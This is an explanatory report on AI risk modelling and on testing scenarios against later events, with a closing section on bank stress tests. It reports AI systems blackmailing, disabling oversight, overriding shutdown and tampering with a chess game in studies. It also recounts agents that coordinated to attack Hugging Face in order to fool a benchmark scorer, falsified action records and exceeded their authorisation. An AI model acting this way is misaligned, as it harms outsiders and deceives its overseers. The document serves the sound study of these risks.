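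Where data are scarce, the assessor does not have to give exact probabilities. The method uses broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and combines them using this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The bands make the uncertainty plain, but they are too coarse to show a doubling of risk. The list can also produce more scenarios than anyone could test. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call the choice "potentially overwhelming". Their method covers fewer scenarios in more detail.

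### The six-step quantitative method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

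| Step | What the team did for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Selected nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states |
| 2. Build a risk model for each | Separated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Used historical rates and past cases, with an expert review of each model |
| 4. Choose indicators of AI capability | Used two benchmarks: 40 hacking-competition tasks (Cybench) and 40 real software flaws (BountyBench) |
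| 5. Estimate how AI changes each factor | Asked nine experts about one scenario, and had language models act as experts to produce more estimates |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Drew values at random from each estimated range many times and calculated the total risk each time |

Choosing the scenarios takes a lot of judgement. Five levels of attacker, 16 infrastructure sectors and seven types of attack give 560 combinations. The team removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. It favoured attacks that were common in the past, and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine scenarios include two pairs in which the main difference is the size of the target, to show whether AI lets attackers attack larger organisations.

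The preference for common attacks makes the baseline easier to estimate, but it also makes the scenarios depend partly on past cases, which modelling is meant to avoid. The team says in the methodology paper that it also includes a few novel features for variety.

The team then divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. It chose this over mapping every route through one typical network because data on specific networks are scarce and the result might not apply to others. In the simplified model, an attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds.

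Some tactics can succeed through several techniques, and the rule for combining them matters. Suppose one technique works with probability 0.3 and another, independently, with probability 0.2:

- If the attacker needs both, the probability is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
- If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.
- If either is enough but the attacker can try only one, it is 0.3 for an attacker who picks the better technique and 0.25 for one who picks at random.

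Analysts must also decide how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test, and they show where a safeguard would help most. However, a detailed model leaves out routes that an expert might have considered when judging a broader step. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, and the combined figure then doesn't correspond to any attack that could happen. Analysts stop dividing a step when an expert can estimate it and further detail would add more error than it removed.

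AI systems available at the time of the study increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help. The team also assumed that attackers can fully use the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so the estimates do not show how much a developer's safeguards reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

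The work is already useful for finding missing tests. None of the benchmarks that met the team's criteria covered social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, so the team had to infer an AI system's effect on phishing partly from its skill at breaking into software. A test developer could improve the hazard model more by writing a good phishing test than by adding another hacking task.

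### Working through one chain

This example, with invented figures, shows how to use a risk model to choose which step to test. Suppose 20 power company employees each attempt an attack twice a year. To succeed, an attacker must run malicious code on an office computer (probability 0.5), reach the control network undetected (0.3) and cut the power before the operators intervene (0.2).

successes a year = 20 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2

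If an AI system raises the chance of reaching the control network to 0.6, the figure doubles:

successes a year = 20 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 2.4

Doubling any other factor would have the same effect, so the formula alone does not show which step to test. The tester also needs an estimate of how much the AI system could change each factor.

| Factor | Without AI | Plausible value with AI | Successes a year if only this changes |
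|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Running code on an office computer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Reaching the control network | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Cutting the power | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

With these estimates, the tester should concentrate on *p*, the chance that attackers reach the control network. If the decision maker would refuse to release a system that led to more than two successes a year, *p* is also the only factor that could change the decision by itself. With the other factors fixed, the yearly total is 4 × *p*, which exceeds two when *p* exceeds 0.5. The test should therefore show whether attackers with the AI system reach the control network more than half the time.

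The most direct test is an uplift study, which compares people who have the AI system with people who do not. About 40 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6. But a study on a simulated network cannot measure whether more employees would attempt an attack if it were easier, so the number of attackers would remain an estimate.

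Testers can also look for the step that takes the most resources from attackers. Murray and colleagues describe a framework by Rodriguez and others (2025), which draws on more than 12,000 real incidents and counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources. Analysts then measure how much AI reduces the resources these steps require. This could reveal a danger that success rates don't measure, such as an AI system that greatly reduces the resources needed to attempt an attack without making it more likely to succeed.

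### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.3 must be the chance that attackers who already have code running on an office computer will reach the control network. An expert who considers each step separately may instead give an average for all attackers.

Suppose half of the 40 attempts come from skilled attackers, whose chances at the three steps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35. For the unskilled attackers, the chances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the total is different:

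- Skilled: 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 2.8
- Unskilled: 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.02

The expected number of successes is now 2.82 a year, compared with 1.2 when the analyst multiplies the averages. In this example, ignoring differences in skill causes a larger error than ignoring the AI system's effect on the middle step. Dependence between steps can also lower the total. If reaching the control network usually alerts the operators, and the chance of cutting the power falls from 0.2 to 0.1 as a result, the expected number falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

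An AI system's abilities are likely to be related too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. If an AI system raised all three original probabilities by half, there would be about 4.1 successes a year. A tester who measured only the middle step would predict 1.8.

Most current risk models assume that their factors are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, although this is rarely justified. Modelling the relationships quickly becomes difficult as factors are added, because 5 factors form 10 pairs and 10 factors form 45. An analyst who has little data on the factors will have even less on how they are related.

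Running the whole attack in a simulation avoids some of this difficulty, because each later step starts from the results of the earlier ones. But with the original probabilities, only about 3 in 100 attempts would succeed. If a tester saw 3 successes in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.6% to 8.5%, or between 0.2 and 3.4 successes a year. It makes sense to run most tests on the step that matters most, and fewer on the whole chain to check whether the steps combine as the model predicts.

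### Filling gaps with expert judgement

No data exist for many of these factors. Murray and colleagues fill the gaps with the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first makes estimates alone. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates individually, and the analyst combines the revised figures. For each factor, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. This order of questions is meant to reduce overconfidence.

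To connect the estimates to tests, the analyst asks the experts about a hypothetical AI system. For example, if a certain programming task were the hardest that the system could reliably solve, how likely would a criminal group be to develop a particular kind of malware with its help? The analyst repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, the analyst can use the answers to convert its benchmark score into a risk estimate without convening the experts again. But the conversion stops being informative once models can solve every task in the benchmark.

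Analysts often check experts' calibration by asking them about quantities whose true values the analysts know. If an expert gives 20 ranges with 90% confidence in each, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 12 do, the expert is overconfident, and the analyst should widen that expert's other ranges or give them less weight. This check is practical for historical rates, such as how often phishing succeeds, but less helpful for the effects of AI systems that do not exist yet, because good judgement about past attacks may not carry over.

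In a different check, described in the methodology paper, the team sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates to review. The team had falsified 3 of them, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all 3 falsified estimates. This suggests the expert was reading critically, but the trial involved only one person and does not show that the estimates the expert accepted were accurate.

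The nine experts in the cyber study varied widely in how certain they were. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. So the estimates are least reliable for the most capable AI systems, which worry decision makers most.

Language models acting as experts gave probabilities close to those of human experts, but predicted smaller increases in quantities and a lower total risk. They were also less uncertain, especially about highly capable AI. Language models can estimate hundreds of factors cheaply, but their agreement with human experts does not prove that either group is right, and Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI. Some participants in their workshop suggested using skilled general forecasters instead, though it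 is unclear how well these forecasters would judge technical steps in an attack.

Uncertainty about each factor adds to uncertainty about the total. If experts know each of the five factors in the power company example only to within a factor of two, at 95% confidence, and their errors are independent, they know the total only to within a factor of about 4.7. The estimate of 1.2 successes a year could then be anything from about 0.25 to 5.7. Comparisons are more reliable, because doubling the chance of reaching the control network doubles the total whether there are 10 attackers or 40, provided nothing else changes. A risk model can therefore help a tester choose between steps even when its annual total is too uncertain to trust.

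### What the 2026 workshop left open

The 22 workshop participants did not agree on how to validate a risk model for a catastrophe that has never happened. Analysts can compare flood models with flood records, but waiting for enough AI catastrophes to check a model would defeat its purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead. An uplift study could test the estimate for one step, and a sensitivity analysis could show whether the conclusion changes when the analyst varies an uncertain figure. If the conclusion is stable, errors in that figure matter less, although the model may still omit the most important path.

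The participants also had no standard for how many scenarios are enough or how detailed each should be. Some were sceptical of adding detail, because a complicated model with poor data can look more accurate than it is. The group did not settle which structure suits which kind of risk either. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams that represent how the probability of each event depends on others) rest on different assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare.

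Most risk models describe a fixed attack against fixed defences, but operators change their passwords during an attack and attackers change their methods afterwards. Analysts could model these reactions, but they would have to estimate many more factors. They could instead keep the model simple and revise it often, but participants said the field lacks the staff and money for that.

Using several models was less disputed. If models with different assumptions give different estimates of the expected damage, but one safeguard does better than another in all of them, a decision maker has good reason to choose it.

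### Separating invention from estimation

Risk models usually start with dangers analysts already have in mind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for imagining new ones. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. The aim is to imagine events in the third group before they happen.

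One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group, with experience in insurance or risk analysis, estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would cause. The organisers combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and commission another story. The idea comes partly from terrorism insurance, where American insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks.

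Carpenter and colleagues separate the two groups so that the estimators can be sceptical. People who have spent weeks writing a frightening story may come to think it likely. An independent group can decide that the event would be terrible but has almost no chance of happening.

In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. A tester could turn the terrorist's request to the AI system into an evaluation scenario. The writers also look for actions that would have prevented the attack, such as monitoring requests to the AI system and checking laboratory supplies.

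A detailed scenario helps ensure that the estimators all consider the same event, which a vague phrase like "AI-enabled terrorism" would not do. But each added detail also narrows the event and so lowers its probability. An attack on one subway system on one February morning is a tiny part of the risk from AI-designed poisons. The scenario's writers need to say which details define the event and which only illustrate it, or the estimates will be too low to be useful.

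Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that ignoring imagined events leads people to underestimate risk. Let λ be the estimated number of such events per year, ξ the average loss from each, and π the chance that an analyst would consider the event without organised speculation. Compared with the estimate from speculation, that analyst's average error is

error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

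Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, and an ordinary analyst has a 20% chance of considering it. On average, the analyst underestimates the expected annual loss by 0.8 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $80 million.

The argument depends on the estimators being roughly right. If they put the chance at 10% when it is really 1%, they overestimate the expected loss by $900 million a year, a much larger error than ignoring the event. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious estimators could trigger unnecessary restrictions, and rely on experienced, independent ones to prevent this. They do not report a trial, so it is unknown whether separating the groups improves the estimates. One could test part of the idea cheaply by asking the writers and an independent group to assess the same stories, then comparing their estimates.

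### The limits of the authors' imagination

Critics can object that all these methods produce only scenarios their authors can imagine. Carpenter and colleagues accept much of this. They expect writers to favour events that resemble familiar ones, are too dramatic or not dramatic enough, or fall within the writers' own fields. Practical choices also narrow the range. The cyber study measures harm in dollars for simplicity, although its authors acknowledge that an attack on infrastructure could also kill people.

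Systematic hazard lists can help because an analyst who works through every item will consider combinations they would otherwise miss. The cyber study produced 560 combinations this way, but the team still had to use its judgement to reduce them to nine. A tester could check this judgement by running a few of the rejected combinations, chosen at random. Some fields also have better lists than others. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent to MITRE ATT&CK for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control over AI systems.

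Carpenter and colleagues recommend having diverse teams generate scenarios and outsiders audit how they do it. For the power company, a useful team might include a grid operator, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and an engineer who works with AI agents. The operator would know about the supplier's remote connection, and the engineer might think of the agent that closes alerts. A new team is also likely to add more than another session with the same team. Still, people with different jobs may share the same blind spots if they have read the same reports.

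Publishing the assumptions lets outsiders find what the team missed. Murray and colleagues publish specific numbers so that other experts can say exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues also want risk modellers to keep a record of each assumption, with its evidence and their confidence in it, so that they know what to reconsider when circumstances change. If the power company replaced its security software, for example, the modellers would need to reconsider the estimate of 0.3 for reaching the control network.

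Publishing a detailed scenario in full could help an attacker, and Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might avoid the behaviour people have prepared for and choose something they have not imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. The workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted organisations. Outsiders could then criticise a model's structure but not all of its numbers.

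These remedies should reduce the number of missing scenarios, but nobody can say how many remain. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough to reject an AI system if the risk from the known paths is already too high, but it is not enough to declare a system safe.

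## Checking modelled scenarios for realism and against later events

A tester can check an incident-derived scenario by confirming that the original failure recurs. A modelled scenario has no original, so the tester has to ask other questions about it:

- Could the situation arise in use? The tester lists every condition the scenario needs and estimates how often real use meets all of them at once.
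- Does the model treat the situation as real? A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and one that takes the scenario for a story may play the villain.
- Would either result change a decision? If a company would release the model whether it passed or failed, the test can't inform the release.

### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* is a good test case for these questions because it had alarming results and drew detailed criticism. Models played an AI assistant at a fictional company. The assistant had a goal that clashed with an executive's plans, faced replacement, and came across an email revealing that someone standing in its way was having an affair. VentureBeat reported that, under both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, the leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs. In other versions, models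 leaked defence blueprints. Fortune (2025) reported that in the most extreme version, most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death.

Some of the conditions are ordinary. Companies let agents read email, and an agent could easily come across a message about its own replacement. It is much less likely to find a damaging secret about the right person at the right moment, with no better way to reach its goal. But rare combinations can occur across enough deployments. Suppose, with invented figures, that three independent conditions each hold in 1 of every 100 deployments. All three would then hold in one deployment in a million, or ten in 10 million. A tester should therefore estimate how rare a situation is before rejecting it as far-fetched.

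It is harder to establish whether the models took the situation as real. Models mention the possibility of a test far more often in artificial scenarios than in ordinary conversations. A tester can compare the blackmail rate in runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with the rate in the other runs, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic warned companies to consider such behaviour when they adopt agents, though Fortune noted that current models were not yet in a position to act out these scenarios. If a company is deciding whether its email agent may send messages without approval, a blackmail rate of 96% is a good reason to require approval. A rate of zero would be a poor reason to drop that requirement, because the scenario covers only one of many ways an unsupervised agent could do damage.

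### The objection that such settings are contrived

The most thorough criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reviews research on AI "scheming", the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Their field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

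Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers who study scheming also prompt the behaviour they report. They point out that Anthropic concedes, in the supplementary material to its blackmail study, that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They accept that the study shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but think it reveals little about propensity, meaning how readily a model does so in less contrived circumstances. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence.

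They have similar complaints about other well-known results. In the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him about being blind, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers had instructed the models to underperform, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues propose adding a control with a harmless cover story. A researcher might tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it resists shutdown if it wavers. The control would give the model an equivalent conflict about desserts, by telling it to recommend one and informing it that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result may reflect confusion over conflicting instructions. For the blackmail scenario, a useful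 control would let the assistant raise its objections with another manager. If blackmail nearly disappeared, the lack of alternatives would explain much of the original rate.

Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expect. One is that a single example is enough when the concern is the worst case, but they respond that an unrepeated example could be a random mistake, like a tennis player's one wrong line call. Another is that the capability is dangerous whatever the model's propensity. They agree that it creates a risk, but consider it a smaller one, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. A third is that the stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, and they answer that weak claims will damage the field's credibility.

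Their criticism is strongest against using such scenarios to estimate how often something will happen. A contrived setting can still show that a failure is possible if the result is repeatable, and results with failure rates of 65% to 96% clearly are. It remains unclear whether the pressures in the scenario resemble those that cause harm outside it, though an incident a year later provided some evidence.

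### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, this was impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

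Early accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described the models as breaking in to steal the answers to the benchmark. The fullest investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reached a different conclusion. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for it. One of them had also expected to find that the models were stealing answers, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

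Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, in less than four hours according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to search their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

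To estimate motives, METR had AI systems label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. For about 60 agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its source code. For about 30, it was to find task solutions or other agents' records. When agents could be given more than one motive, 97 were labelled as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The early accounts were therefore incomplete but had some basis. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

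### Matching earlier scenarios to the incidents of 2026

The test closest to the July attack, among those Summerfield and colleagues review, is a chess game. Bondarenko and others (2025) had models play against a powerful chess engine, and some models altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for o3, but object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when these may just have been bad moves.

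In another study in their review, Meinke and others (2025) told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some disabled an oversight mechanism. In a third test, models solving maths problems received an instruction to shut down, and some overwrote the shutdown command.

The table compares these scenarios, the blackmail study and the prompt-injection benchmark InjecAgent with events in 2026.

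| Earlier scenario | Prediction | What happened | Difference in trigger or motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against a superior engine | An agent that can't win fairly will tamper with the game | Agents with impossible tasks tried to fool the scorer, then attacked Hugging Face | Similar trigger and motive, but hundreds of agents cooperated and the target was an outside company |
| Disabling oversight | A model will disable oversight if its developers' aims conflict with its assigned goal | Some of the same agents falsified parts of the records of their actions | The agents feared failing the task, and mainly wanted to mislead an automated scorer |
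| Blackmail at a fictional company | A model will harm someone to avoid replacement or protect its goal | Agents harmed an outside company | The agents had a goal to protect, but METR lists no motive of avoiding replacement |
| Shutdown during maths problems | A model will override an instruction to shut down | The agent OpenClaw reportedly carried on trying to delete a user's emails after she told it to stop | In the test, models changed the shutdown command. OpenClaw may have ignored or misread its instructions |
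| InjecAgent | Attackers will hide instructions in text that an AI system reads | A petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions, apparently aimed at the court's AI system | Same method, but an attempt does not show that the method worked |

The chess test deserves the most credit because it showed that an agent given a task it cannot complete fairly can respond by tampering with whatever decides success. A developer who took this seriously could have checked its benchmarks for impossible tasks, or watched agents more closely once they concluded that a task was impossible. OpenAI's long-running model had also kept looking for ways round restrictions.

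The blackmail study fits the July incident much less well. Some agents accepted the early end of their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. However, METR does not report that anyone threatened the agents with replacement, so the incident did not test the study's prediction.

None of these scenarios captured the agents' cooperation. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent, explaining why it would go ahead, wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR mentions that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain the cooperation. A test with a single agent could not have shown the effect of other agents, so the later reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, which included a message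 board the agent could use, is a valuable addition.

The incident also bears on the objection about contrived settings, because it suggests that a scenario's strangeness is a poor guide to whether it can happen. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if they had been told as fiction. But the attack does not show that agents behave this way in ordinary work. It began in a hacking test with cyber safeguards deliberately switched off, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

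The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't settle whether models scheme. OpenAI's instructions restricted the agents to one flaw, so the attack was not part of their task. But some agents may have thought they were following instructions, because coordinating agents assigned them parts of the attack. For 25 of the 100 agents, METR's labels include a direct assignment or a division of labour among the agent's reasons. OpenAI also gave the agents the goal of passing the task. Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. Their behaviour looks more like an extreme form of gaming a badly specified objective than the pursuit of a secret goal. Summerfield and colleagues consider such gaming a well-established problem.

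Knowing that they were in a test and would be scored also did not stop the agents from breaking into a real company's systems. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", meaning that Hugging Face was off limits. A tester should therefore check separately whether a model suspects a test and whether it understands that its actions affect outsiders. A model that correctly suspects a test but is indifferent to its effects on outsiders is dangerous to test on a connected system.

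### Why vague scenarios seem to come true

After a dramatic event, people can easily find earlier works that seem to have predicted it. In *From simulation to reality*, Duque (2026) wrote that the attack brought to mind the line "Life finds a way" from the film *Jurassic Park*, and called the film's story of failed safeguards "eerily prescient". The line would fit almost any system escaping for any reason, so it could not have helped a tester choose between checking for impossible tasks and checking for threats of replacement.

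Loose matching can make a whole collection of scenarios look successful. Suppose analysts describe 20 scenarios by five features (trigger, motive, action, target and harm), and each feature has a 30% chance of matching a given incident by luck. If two matching features are enough to call a scenario confirmed, about 9 of the 20 will be confirmed by luck alone. If the analysts require four, the expected number falls to 0.6.

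For a fair backtest, testers need to record these features before the event, along with what would count against the scenario. After an incident, they can use the questions METR wants investigators to ask. According to The Decoder, these include which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR's investigation of the July attack did not cover the last question, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the chess players and the ExploitGym agents cheated for the same underlying reason.

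A backtest also has to count events that no scenario covered and scenarios that no event has matched. Unmatched scenarios can take a long time to test. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a decade, so a decade without it is very weak evidence against the scenario.

### Testing one step in a laboratory

Testers can check some parts of a risk model before any harm occurs. Many models of biological risk include a step where a novice uses an AI system to learn laboratory work. Leading AI systems do better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and an analyst might infer that they would help novices a great deal.

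In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that inference with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off.

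The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five using the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with language models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps across four tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that language models raise the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had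 completed the tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

These results would matter to an analyst who had assumed a fivefold improvement based on written tests. They would be less useful to a decision maker who wanted to restrict access if models doubled a novice's chances, since neither interval excludes a doubling. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

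The trial also helps explain why written tests can mislead. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often made mistakes in a task that involved analysing sequences and recommending materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using models. The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025 and would be weak evidence that a late-2026 model is safe.

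### Whether attackers would use the capability

Even a perfect measurement of what an AI system lets people do would not show whether they will do it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that tests of hacking ability are often presented as direct evidence of risk but cover only part of it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise and helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to carry out attacks.

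The main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails cheaply. A separate industry count of phishing fell sharply in spring 2023, which its compilers attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If they were right, attackers lacked domains rather than well-written emails.

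Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing an AI system's emails are would measure a skill those scammers don't want.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence on adoption is old. They wrote in January 2025, using figures mostly from 2023, and suggest that attackers might just be adopting the tools gradually. By November 2025, Anthropic had reported a large cyberattack that used Claude Code. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test also has no prompts, out of 100, that cover gaining initial access or moving between machines, so it would not help with the crucial step in the power company example.

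Their broader point still holds for misuse. In that example, testing the AI system could not show how many attackers there would be or how many attempts they would make. Interviews with investigators, prices on criminal markets and records of detected misuse could at least narrow the estimates. But the argument does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because no human attacker had to decide that the tool was worth using.

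### Comparing artificial scenarios with ordinary conversations

Sheahan and Carroll compared how models rank in artificial scenarios and in ordinary conversations. One would expect the rankings to differ if the scenarios were too contrived to reveal anything about normal behaviour. The artificial scenarios came from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long conversations that probe for serious failures such as deception and undermining oversight. For the ordinary conversations, they had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to classify each reply as misaligned or not.

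Eleven models had results from both methods, and the two rankings were almost identical. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the same model ranked higher under both methods in 53 of 55 pairs.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. In that case, inexpensive tests on everyday prompts would help predict serious failures. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or excessive compliance, that also turn up in ordinary conversations. Petri's ranking would then measure general quality well but reveal little about the rare failures its scenarios target.

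The high correlation does not support one explanation over the other. Newer models tended to do better on both measures, and a shared trend can produce a high correlation even between tests of different things. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the published Petri results from release dates, and the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

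Researchers could separate the two explanations by ranking the models again on only Petri's most serious failures and comparing models released at about the same time. If the agreement with WildChat persisted, the case for a general tendency would be much stronger. If it disappeared, testers would have to look at the serious failures one by one, because a model with a good overall score could still have them.

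## How banking, insurance and automated driving choose test scenarios

AI testers can check their scenarios against only a few years of later events. Banks, insurers and developers of self-driving cars have been choosing between past cases and imagined ones for longer, and some of their mistakes were very expensive.

### Banks' stress tests before the financial crisis

In a stress test, a bank estimates what a severe but plausible event would do to its finances. For a historical scenario, analysts apply the market movements of a past crisis to the bank's current holdings. For a hypothetical scenario, they estimate the effects of an event that has not happened, such as several large borrowers failing in the same week. Banks also run simpler sensitivity tests, in which they change one figure without asking what might cause the change. For example, they might assume that share prices fall by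 10%, 20% and 30%.

Historical and hypothetical scenarios both failed to prepare banks for the crisis of 2007–2009. According to the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), the scenarios that banks called severe before the crisis typically produced losses no larger than one quarter's earnings, and usually much smaller. The actual losses were far larger. The committee, an international group of banking supervisors, based its review on questionnaires, workshops and discussions with the industry. The review gives no figures for individual banks, so it is good evidence of which faults were common but not of which did the most damage.

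One fault was that most banks treated risk as stationary. They estimated it from past statistical relationships, and after a long calm period the data contained few signs of severe shocks. The relationships between losses also changed during the crisis. Suppose two parts of a bank each have a 5% chance of a large loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If a loss in one part raises the chance in the other to 60%, the chance of both is 3%, or 12 times as high.

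Banks also ignored how other institutions would react. When American mortgage borrowers began to default, the prices of the complicated securities built from their loans fell. Investors could not tell what these securities were worth and stopped buying them, which left banks holding loans they had planned to sell. Banks hoarded cash and became unwilling to lend to each other. Investors who needed money sold whatever they still could, so the trouble spread to other markets.

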